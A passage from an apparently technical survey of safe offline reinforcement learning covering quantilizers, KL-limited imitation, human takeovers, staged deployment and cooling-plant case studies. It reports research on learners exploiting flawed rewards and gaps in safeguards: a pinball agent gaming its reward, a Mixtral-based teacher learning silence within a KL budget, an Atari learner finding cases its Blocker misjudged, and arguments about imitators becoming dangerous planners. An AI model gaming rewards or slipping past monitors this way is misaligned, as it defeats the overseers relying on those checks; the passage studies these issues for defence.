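2. A language model receives an explanation of the state variables, the safety rule in words, and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. It writes a program that labels any state safe or unsafe.
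3. The researchers check this program on up to 100 known violations, all of which it must recognise. The share of logged safe states that it calls unsafe must also fall within a chosen range. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
4. Starting from logged states, the learner simulates short runs with its current policy plus random noise, and keeps only the runs that contain a violation.
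5. From the log and these simulated violations, it estimates for every state whether some policy could still avoid a violation, using whichever of its models gives the worst prediction. The final policy avoids states from which no escape seems possible.

The strictness in the second step compensates for errors in the models. In the car example, suppose the program labels everything within 5 metres of the wall unsafe. Even with full braking, the car enters this zone after about 0.26 seconds and hits the wall after 0.56. The simulation then has to run only about half as long to detect the danger, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate.

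The costs in PROCO therefore come from a person's sentence, a language model's interpretation of it and a learned model's predictions about states that the log may not contain. A mistake in any of these can end up in the policy. Xue and colleagues found that leaving out either the instruction to be strict or the check on known violations made policies less safe. Policies were also less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave similar results.

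They tested the method on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and five with speed limits, after deleting every violation from the logs. Plain cloning was safe on none of the 17. The table shows three existing methods with and without PROCO:

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
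| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Adding PROCO to FISOR greatly improves safety but also greatly reduces reward, although part of the reward that FISOR earned alone came from violating the constraint. The standard for "safe" is also lenient, since a policy passes with an average of up to 10 unsafe steps per episode, although the stated aim is zero. FISOR with PROCO had no recorded unsafe steps on only two tasks.

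The logs in this experiment also differ from those of a careful operator. The original data contained many violations, and even with those deleted, many of the remaining states are close enough to the boundary that a short simulation can reach a violation. With logs from an operator who always stayed far from the boundary, the model would have to extrapolate much further. The check also required 100 real violations.

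### Limiting harm by staying close to the operator

Engineers who cannot describe the danger can still keep the new policy close to an operator who avoided it. For a single decision, the resulting guarantee is simple. If harm is never negative and the new policy takes no action more than C times as often as the operator, then

average harm under π ≤ C × average harm under b

because every harmful action becomes at most C times as likely. For a boiler policy that pushes in 10% of normal-state decisions instead of 5%, C is 2, so the expected harm of one decision at most doubles. Nobody has to know which action is harmful or why.

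Jessica Taylor (2016) built a decision rule called a quantilizer on this idea. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a person might take by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the top few per cent (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). Suppose a person would choose a disastrous plan 0.1% of the time, and a flawed measure of usefulness ranks that plan first. A program that always takes the highest-ranked plan would choose it every time. A quantilizer would choose it 1% of the time if it draws from the top 10%, and 10% of the time if it draws from the top 1%. In general, drawing from the top tenth multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected usefulness.

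Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when this guarantee holds. It requires a limit on how much good an action can do that the measure of usefulness doesn't capture. Without that limit, beneficial actions may offset harmful ones in the operator's average but not in the quantilizer's. If half of the operator's actions do 100 points of unmeasured harm and half do 100 points of unmeasured good, the operator's average is zero, but a quantilizer that draws from the top half by measured usefulness could do 100 points of harm every time.

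Carey also points out that rules which add a reward term to an imitation term have no such guarantee when actions are real numbers. TD3+BC is one of these rules. If it sets a valve to exactly 0.8137, an operator whose settings vary continuously has zero probability of choosing that exact value, so the ratio has no upper bound.

In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human play on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. A reinforcement learner exploited the flaw every time, for example by trapping a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers performed better than this learner on all three tasks, but only one clearly outperformed plain imitation, on a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. They may have fallen short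 there because they had only samples of the human play and a learned approximation of it.

### From one decision to a whole episode

If a quantilizer draws again from the top tenth of actions at each of ten decisions, the probability ratios multiply, and some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the operator. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends them to sequences of decisions under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy in a reasonable time.

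A less pessimistic limit uses the mean squared ratio from the discussion of reweighting. The probability of an accident E under the new policy is the average, over logged episodes, of the importance ratio multiplied by 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

P_π(E) ≤ √(mean squared ratio × P_b(E))

For the boiler policy that pushes 10% of the time, the mean squared ratio is 1.67 over ten decisions and 169 over 100. Suppose the old controller had an accident in one episode out of 10,000. The new accident rate depends on what causes the accidents:

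| | 10 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Old accident rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| New rate if accidents have nothing to do with pushing | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| New rate if every push carries the same small risk | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| New rate if accidents happen only in the episodes with the most pushes | 0.2% | 6% |
| Limit from the formula | 1.3% | 13% |

The last row gives upper limits, and the true rate will often be much lower, but the fourth row shows that a large increase is possible. Suppose a relief valve overheats if the boiler gets 16 or more pushes in 100 decisions. This happens in fewer than 4 episodes out of 100,000 under the old controller. It happens in about 4% of episodes under the new policy, or 1,000 times as often, even though no single decision is more than twice as likely to be a push.

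A limit of 13% would not reassure a plant manager. Lowering it to one in 1,000 over 100 decisions would require an old accident rate below about one in 170 million episodes, and no plant has a log long enough to prove that. With a log of 10,000 episodes and no accidents, the old rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would make the limits 2.2% over ten decisions and about 23% over 100. There is no limit without coverage, for instance if the new policy ever holds at high pressure.

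### When the operator is a learned copy

These limits compare the new policy with the real operator. That is straightforward when the operator is a fixed controller, but for a human expert, engineers usually have only a learned copy, and staying close to the copy may not be enough. Suppose the operator never holds at high pressure, but a copy that fits the log almost perfectly gives holding a probability of 0.1%. A new policy that holds 0.2% of the time is only twice as likely to hold as the copy, but it does something the operator would never do.

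In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a skilled optimiser will find and use such gaps. They study the KL divergence, a common measure of how far one policy departs from another. It is the average of ln(π/b) over what the new policy does, measured in nats, where π and b are the probabilities that the new policy and the copy assign to the same behaviour. If the new policy always does something that the copy does in one episode out of 22,026, its divergence from the copy is 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

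Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation that fits the log, and add a clause that says "once X has happened, do whatever earns the most reward", where X is an event that has never happened so far.
2. The log cannot distinguish the two versions, because they make the same predictions until X happens. If the clause takes 20 bits to write down, the amended version keeps about a millionth of the original's weight.
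3. When X happens, a reward-seeking policy can begin to act as the clause describes. Its first few actions look very unlikely to the imitator, but they also count as evidence for the amended version, which soon predicts the rest.
4. The total divergence is therefore at most about 14 nats, however long the policy goes on.

The imitator makes the same mistake as the model in the allergy example, which took its own prescriptions as evidence of what a clinician knew. Longer logs hardly help, because they rule out only events that have already occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is worrying only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, as it may be when the reward poorly describes what people want.

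Replacing the KL divergence with another measure can make things worse. For example, a limit on total variation might allow the probability of any set of episodes to change by at most one percentage point. The policy could then burst the boiler in up to 1% of episodes, even if engineers compare it with the real operator and the operator never had an accident. A limit on the KL divergence from the real operator rules this out, because any outcome with zero probability under the operator must also have zero probability under the policy.

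Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. A learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward increased with how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Mixtral also served as the copy that the learner had to stay close to, and the learner could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

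With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself would continue the pattern of empty lines on both sides. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and preferred unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the share of silences stayed the same or rose, although the divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved much further from real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

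The experiment supports the claim that a copy allows simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test the theorem's assumption that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are generally simple. The silence was bad teaching but harmed nobody. The researchers discarded one of their seven trained agents because it did not learn to earn enough reward. They also acknowledge that no real system works like the idealised imitator.

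### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that avoids the problem in theory. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the expert's behaviour and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the expert what to do.

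Suppose the boiler shows an unfamiliar reading, and two explanations of the operator are equally plausible. In one, the operator always vents; in the other, the operator vents 60% of the time and holds 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either explanation gives it, so it vents 60% of the time, never holds, and otherwise asks the operator. Each time the operator answers by venting, the second explanation becomes less plausible. If the imitator drops an explanation once its share of the weight falls below 5%, it stops asking after six such answers.

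As long as the true explanation remains in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. Cohen and colleagues show that this restores the guarantee, because a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the expert. But to keep the true explanation in the set with high probability, the imitator has to retain explanations with very little weight. In the boiler example, a threshold just under 5% gives only 90% confidence. With 1,000 equally likely explanations at the start, 99% confidence requires a threshold below 0.001%, and the imitator then asks much more often.

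The method has other costs too:

- **The expert has to stay available.** The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite over infinite time, so questions become rare, but they may never stop. For example, the probability could fall as 1/√t, where t is the number of decisions so far. The imitator would then ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 decisions and about 2,000 in the first million.
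- **Someone has to answer in time.** An imitator that waits for an answer is in effect holding, and on a boiler at high pressure that may be the dangerous choice.
- **Nobody can run it exactly.** The calculation is intractable. One possible approximation trains several models and takes the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

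This imitator also learns while it runs, so its safety depends on a live expert as well as on the log.

### The faults of the original

A faithful copy reproduces the expert's faults. If an operator has one accident in 10,000 episodes, a copy with the same accident rate will cause about one accident a day when it runs 1,000 boilers through ten episodes each a day. A quantilizer or a value learner that stays close to this operator starts from the same rate and may raise it. Explicit requirements can do better, as they did on Zhou and Li's grid, but only for dangers that somebody has described.

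David Krueger raised a more fundamental worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should come to approximate a planner when trained to imitate them. Krueger is mainly concerned that the model might plan better than the people it copies, since perfect planning may be simpler to describe than flawed human planning. It could then pursue some goal more effectively than they would, without sharing all their reasons for restraint. He concedes that the model's mistakes may be harmless and the approximation good enough. One commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, agreed that the issue was general but said that some researchers had already taken it into account, and asked for examples of proposals that had not.

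Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine Krueger's argument and five others for the view that imitating humans could lead to human extinction, and explain why they think all six are mistaken. One general reason for optimism is that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and a superhuman planner could be detected whenever it acted differently from them. This is more reassuring for situations like those in the log than for new ones, where training constrains the imitator less, as the theorem about unprecedented events shows.

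The optimism about imitation is compatible with the warning from the Mixtral experiment. If the copy gives a behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, a program that simply acts as the copy predicts will rarely produce it, but a learner that seeks reward can come to produce it regularly.

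## Putting a policy learned from logs into live operation

A policy learned offline acts for the first time after training is over. Its designers have usually tested it against the log, for example by reweighting the logged data, but these tests cover only the states and actions in the log. In live operation, the policy takes actions in different proportions than the old operator did, and the equipment may end up in states that the log lacks. The first live use therefore carries the same kind of risk as exploration, even though the policy always takes the action that looks best, because nobody knows what some of these actions will do.

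The relief valve overheats if the boiler gets 16 or more pushes in 100 decisions. At ten episodes of 100 decisions a day, the old controller, which pushes 5% of the time, overheats the valve less than once in six years. The new policy pushes 10% of the time and overheats it every two or three days. A five-year log of the old controller may well contain no overheated valve, but the new policy would probably overheat one in its first week of live operation.

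In supervised learning, engineers can test a program on data held back from training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this often fails for policies, because the held-back data come from the old policy and the new one will meet different situations. They consider it hard to judge an offline policy without running it.

### From silent running to full authority

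Engineers can limit the risk by handing over control in stages. They usually begin with silent running, in which the policy receives live sensor readings and computes an action at every step but never sends it to the equipment, which the operator still controls. A few weeks of this can reveal faults such as missing readings, a sensor that reports in the wrong unit, calculations that take too long, or absurd proposals in ordinary situations.

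Silent running can't show what the policy's actions would lead to, because the operator's actions still produce all the states. The program that learned to brake when a dashboard light is on would look excellent at this stage, because a person is still pressing the pedal and turning on the light.

At the advice stage, the operator sees each proposed action and accepts or rejects it. The operator's objections are valuable because they may reflect things no sensor records. The results of accepted advice are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the policy proposes 100 pushes, and during ten of them a pump is rattling and a push would force an emergency shutdown. The operator rejects those ten, and the other 90 go well. The record of accepted advice contains no shutdowns, but the policy would have caused ten without the operator.

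Under limited authority, the policy controls part of the equipment, or all of it within narrow limits, with a fallback controller ready to take over. Its actions now have real consequences, but other controllers may hide some of them. Suppose a room has eleven cooling units, and a new policy runs four of them 10% too weakly. The other seven make up for it by cooling about 6% more, and the temperature stays normal. Once the policy runs all eleven, there are no other units to make up for the error.

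The fallback controller also has to cope with situations it would never have caused. Say the pressure must stay below 12 bar, and a vent takes two minutes to stop a rise. Under the old controller, the pressure never rose faster than 0.2 bar per minute, so a takeover at 11.6 bar seems early enough. If the new policy raises the pressure by 0.5 bar per minute, it can reach 12.6 bar before the vent stops the rise.

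Giving the policy full authority removes these distortions, but rare events and unusual seasons still take time to appear. For example, a cooling policy that starts in October has not yet run during a heatwave.

Engineers may also have to choose among several candidates, since different training methods and settings produce different policies. Li and colleagues turn the choice into a live experiment. One candidate runs for an episode under a human supervisor. Its score is the reward it earned, minus a penalty for each action with which the supervisor disagreed. The next episode goes to the candidate with the highest value of

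average score so far + β/√n

where n is the number of episodes that the candidate has run and β sets the weight of the bonus. With β = 1, a candidate that averages 0.6 over 25 episodes gets 0.8, while one that averages 0.4 over four episodes gets 0.9 and therefore runs next. On benchmark tasks in robot movement and traffic-light control, this rule found the best candidate in about 100 episodes. However, the bonus favours the policies with the fewest trials, which on a plant are the ones that engineers know least about.

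### DAgger and human takeovers

DAgger, the method by Ross and colleagues, deals with compounding errors by collecting the expert's advice in the situations that the copy itself produces:

1. The engineer trains a first copy on the expert's log, as in ordinary cloning.
2. The copy runs, and the log records the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may still make a random share of the decisions, and this share shrinks from round to round.
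3. The expert looks at the recorded states and gives the action that he or she would have taken in each.
4. The engineer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new copy on the whole set.
5. The procedure returns to step 2. After the last round, the engineer keeps the copy that did best in testing.

If a learned policy drifts 30 centimetres from the lane centre, the next training set will contain images from that position and the steering angles that lead back to the centre. Training then reduces errors in the states the policy reaches in use, which keeps the errors from compounding as long as mistakes are recoverable.

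Step 2 is risky because the copy controls the car, and an expert who only labels the images afterwards cannot keep it on the road. Some labels are also hard to give, because a driver looking at a picture cannot feel how the car responds to the wheel.

Later variants let a person take over during the run, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several of them. It describes HG-DAgger as letting the supervisor decide when to take control, while ThriftyDAgger uses estimates of novelty and risk to decide when the robot needs help. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward and applies off-policy learning, so the supervisor's corrections need not be close to optimal. This helps when someone can see that a robot is about to drop a glass but cannot steer it well enough to prevent that. HIL-SERL stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

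Takeovers prevent damage, but if the supervisor steps in early, the data won't show whether the copy would have recovered by itself or caused an accident. Somebody also has to keep watching. *UniIntervene++* addresses this with a second learning program that decides when to intervene, which action to substitute and when to return control, with a person as the last safeguard.

### Teaching a program to block dangerous actions

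An earlier experiment tested the limits of human supervision for a learner that had no log to start from. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

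For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The learner received a penalty each time. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set it to block in doubtful cases. The Blocker supervised the game at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

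Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. They did not stop entirely because the learner found situations that the Blocker misjudged. In seeking reward, the learner had exploited gaps in the Blocker's imitation of a person, as the silent teacher did with Mixtral.

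Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to the learner forgetting the penalty after it had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough, so that it had to enter the zone again to relearn it. A learner like this would still need the safeguard after a successful training period.

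The human labour was practical only because the dangers were common and simple. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time. Suppose a blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions. If the learner attempts one in every 100 decisions, a person has to watch 100,000 decisions, which takes less than three hours at ten per second. If it attempts one in every million, the person has to watch a billion, which takes more than three years without a break. Starting from a competent policy learned from logs makes dangerous attempts rarer, which reduces the harm but means a person has to watch for longer to collect enough examples for a blocker.

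The supervisor could also avert all of the chosen catastrophes at the last moment, and needed no skill at the game. A supervisor of a chemical reactor, however, may have to recognise the danger many minutes earlier.

### Robots that practise after watching people

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts. Its model π\*0.6 receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a training method called RECAP:

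1. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, which cover many tasks and different robots.
2. The robot attempts a chosen task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and they may take over to correct mistakes.
3. A second network learns from all the data to predict how far the robot is from completing the task and to recognise failures.
4. The change in this prediction over a short stretch of actions determines whether the stretch gets a good or a bad label.
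5. The model trains again on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, engineers set the input to "good".

Steps 2 to 5 can then repeat. To illustrate the labels, suppose the second network predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot got 20 steps closer to the end in ten steps, so these actions have an advantage of 10. If the later prediction is 95 instead, the advantage is −5.

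The second network estimates how well the people and policies that produced the data usually do from each situation. Training therefore never requires estimating the value of an action that isn't in the data, which avoids the extrapolation errors of ordinary Q-learning. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-learning estimate could be better in principle, but they found theirs simple and highly reliable. They also prefer labels to weighted cloning, because weighting would discard much of the information in the bad attempts.

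On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These are the company's own results and have not been independently checked. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes how another team adapted RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, with a person intervening only to correct erratic or failing behaviour. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't replicate the original figures.

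The method depends on mistakes doing little harm. A failed attempt may crumple a shirt or spill some coffee, and the next round of training can use data from the attempt. A boiler operator could not collect failures this way.

### Why performance can drop when live learning starts

A policy learned from logs can continue learning by reinforcement, but its performance may drop before it improves. Saunders and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning after imitation can introduce catastrophic behaviour. CQL's pessimistic training adds another difficulty because it lowers value estimates to discourage actions the logs don't support, and the estimates can end up far below the actual returns.

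Suppose a policy's usual action in some state is worth 10, but its estimate after offline training is 2. During live learning, the policy tries an alternative that is worth 5. The new data raise the alternative's estimate to 5, which is higher than 2, so the learner switches to the worse action. It may not switch back until live data have also corrected the estimate for the usual action. Until then, the plant performs worse because the offline estimates were on the wrong scale.

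*Cal-QL* (2023) addresses this by putting a floor under the pessimism. The method estimates what a reference policy, typically the behaviour policy, earns from each state, using the returns in the log. In CQL's penalty, it then replaces the estimate that the penalty pushes down with

max(Q(s,a), V_b(s))

where V_b(s) is the reference policy's value. Once an estimate has fallen to this value, the penalty pushes it no further. If the old operator earned 7 on average in the example, the estimate for the usual action stays near 7 or above, and an alternative that turns out to be worth 5 no longer looks better.

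The floor doesn't make exploration safe. The learner still has to try the alternative to find out that it is worth 5, and it could choose an alternative worth 8 over the better action for a while. The correction also helps less if the operator performed poorly, because the floor is then low.

### A cautious policy that limits exploration

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm of live learning with a cautious policy called a prior, which engineers can obtain from logs or from a simulator. Its method, SOOPER, fits several models of the system to the data and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Before each action, it adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes this action and the prior controls everything afterwards. The learner may act only if the total is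 below a set budget; otherwise the prior acts.

With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, for example, the learner may take an action with an estimated further cost of 2.5. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the prior takes over. (The full calculation gives later costs less weight.)

The learner trains on episodes simulated by its own models. Each episode ends where the prior policy would have to take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would collect from there. Training therefore favours policies that avoid a takeover when they can safely collect more reward on their own. A bonus for actions with uncertain results leads the learner to collect useful data. As the data accumulate, the uncertainty falls and the prior has to take over less often.

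Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in use meets the cost limit in every round of learning and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the system responds smoothly to actions, that the models' uncertainty ranges contain the true values, and that the prior is safe in every system consistent with the initial data. The last condition is hard to meet for a policy learned from logs, because a log without accidents may contain no evidence of where the danger begins. The limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can still exceed it.

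In one test, the prior came from two million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task. SOOPER improved on it while keeping to the limit, and outperformed the other methods. Wendl and colleagues also used a prior from a simulator to train a real remote-controlled race car, which had to steer around three tyres while making 60 decisions per second. Over five training runs, the final policies earned about twice as much reward as the prior and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The developers ran these tests themselves, and in the car test a collision with a tyre would have been a minor accident.

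### Cooling a data centre with a policy learned from PID logs

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested learning from a fixed controller's logs in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, which blow air over pipes of chilled water and then past the servers. PID controllers had set the fan speeds and water valves. The training data were 20 months of logs from one room and 15 months from the other, about 320,000 records in total.

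These logs covered a narrow range of actions, so Zhan and colleagues built knowledge of physics into their method. It resembles TD3+BC but adds a map of which units affect which sensors, as well as the symmetry between forward and backward motion used in the small-data method by Cheng and colleagues. The reward penalises energy use and high temperatures. The learned policy generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further. Slowing a fan by 10% saves about 27% of its electricity, because its power rises with the cube of its speed.

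Zhan and colleagues checked candidate policies with offline estimates and by inspecting their outputs before giving them control. The data centre's operator allowed control of four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. To avoid sudden changes, the software averaged each command with the four before it. The team tuned the balance between high estimated value and imitation during the experiments, so live results also influenced the choice of policy.

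In room A, the cooling units used 4.3% or 4.4% as much electricity as the servers under PID control, and 3.4% when the policy controlled every unit. In room B, the figure fell from 6.0% to 4.9%. Savings ranged from 14% to 21% across all the comparisons listed. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and the team observed no temperature violations.

The percentages cover only the cooling units, not the data centre's whole cooling system. In room B, the units' power fell by about 7 kilowatts, or roughly 1% of what the servers used. Opening the valves further could also shift some work to the chillers that supply the cold water. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed in two before-and-after comparisons. This makes a large shift less likely, but the comparisons did not measure the chillers' electricity use.

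Zhan and colleagues did not randomise the comparison with PID control. They selected periods with similar server loads, and the largest savings come from comparing runs in October and November with PID operation in May. In a longer test, the policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14, so a change in conditions between the two periods could have affected the result. Even with no violations in 2,000 hours, the true rate could still be about one every four weeks.

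The results come from the developers. Four authors work for Global Data Solutions, a company that helped fund the research and supported the experiments. The project page of Zhan and colleagues also advertises jobs at a start-up the research team is building. The work appeared at a major machine-learning conference, but no outside group measured the savings.

Zhan and colleagues also compared methods on a smaller system with 22 real servers and one cooling unit, where mistakes mattered less. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads and had to keep the cold air below 22°C. A policy trained with CQL, a pessimistic method, used less energy than some alternatives but did poorly at keeping the air below the limit, even though this system's log covered more varied loads and settings than the data centre's.

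### Cooling buildings with live exploration

DeepMind and Google had more trouble with a fixed controller's logs when they worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, on the chilled-water plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). They had less than a year of logs from the deterministic, rule-based controller, and many of its settings hardly ever changed.

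The neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's needs while ignoring the actions. Their average prediction error was low, but they were useless for choosing better actions. Luo and colleagues discovered this by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should increase energy use. Giving the networks fewer, carefully chosen inputs helped, but they still failed to learn what the condenser pumps did. The team eventually trained only on data from when its own program, BCOOLER, had been in control, although the old controller's log was about ten times as large.

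BCOOLER therefore relied on live exploration. It learned from its new data every day and chose a setting every five minutes. In 95% of decisions, it took the action with the best predicted result after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it chose among promising actions, favouring those with more uncertain predictions. It therefore made about 14 exploratory decisions per day, or roughly 650 at each site if it was in control every other day for three months.

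Several safeguards restricted this exploration. Each action had to satisfy 59 constraints, and BCOOLER also rejected actions that it predicted would break any of 24 limits on sensor readings. An operator had to switch it on, and either the developers or Trane could switch it off. The old controller took over automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no permissible action. Some readings still went outside their limits, about as often as under the old controller. Some of these limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

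The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The experiment was better designed than the one in the data centre, because BCOOLER and the old controller alternated daily. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after every switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling needs. Engineers had also improved the old controller before the test, so BCOOLER was measured against a stronger baseline. However, both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and nobody independent checked the figures.

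It is unclear why Zhan and colleagues could learn from PID logs when this team got so little from the logs of its rule-based controller. The PID logs had a similar weakness, because the controllers left several fans at almost constant speeds for long periods. The physical knowledge built into the data-centre method probably helped, since a policy trained without the symmetry saved less energy on the smaller system. But the two projects controlled different equipment, so comparing their results cannot show how much this knowledge contributed to the difference.

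### Controllers trained in a simulator

Some industrial controllers, including the agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, learn by trial and error in a simulator rather than from logs, so their performance is not evidence for learning from plant logs. Training in a simulator avoids damage to the plant, but the first live use is still trial and error wherever the simulator differs from the plant.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and heat storage. Engineers had adjusted a simulator of the network to real measurements, and its electricity and gas totals over two days were within about 6% of the measured ones. In live operation, a rule-based controller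 took over whenever the storage temperature left a permitted range.

| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Live, rules | Live, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from the target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

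In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. On the real system, it cost about 4% more than the rules and supplied heat less reliably. It operated stably, but it kept one of the heat and power units off all the time and repeatedly switched the storage between charging and discharging. Each live test lasted only three days and began from different conditions, so the cost difference is uncertain. Those limitations are less likely to explain the larger temperature shortfall. The developers again took the measurements themselves, though here they published an unfavourable result.

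Bloor and colleagues' method for biological batch processes combines a simulator with live data. It first trains a policy on an approximate model, then continues training it on the real process so that the policy can adapt to what the model got wrong. Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline learning from the factory's operating records, partly because a detailed simulator takes so much work to build and has to be updated whenever the plant changes.

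## Logs in place of live trials for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents also have to choose between logs, simulators and live trials. In such an agent, a language model reads a task, sends commands to other software and reads the results until it considers the task finished. The earlier vocabulary carries over:

- The state is the conversation so far, including everything that the tools have returned.
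- The action is the next message or tool call, such as a database query.
- The log is a set of human demonstrations or recorded sessions.
- An episode is one session, and its horizon is the number of messages and tool calls.

A language model writes each action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model produced the log, engineers can save these probabilities exactly, which nobody can do for a human expert. But reweighting the log to evaluate a new model still fails in long sessions, because the ratios between the two models' probabilities are multiplied across all the tokens. If the mean squared ratio is only 1.01 per token, it is about 21,000 for a session of 1,000 tokens, so a log of 21,000 sessions would give about as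 much information as one session with the new model.

### Fine-tuning first, live trials second

According to *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train agents in two stages. They first fine-tune the agent on expert sessions, which is behavioural cloning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and learns from its scores. One common method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose an agent tries to buy a particular pair of shoes eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25, so the successful sessions are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the actions in the successful sessions more likely.

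The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because their scores are equal. Only 8% of groups of eight attempts include a success if the agent succeeds 1% of the time, compared with 94% if it succeeds 30% of the time. Fine-tuning raises the starting success rate, much as watching a driver helped Smart and Kaelbling's robot reach its first reward.

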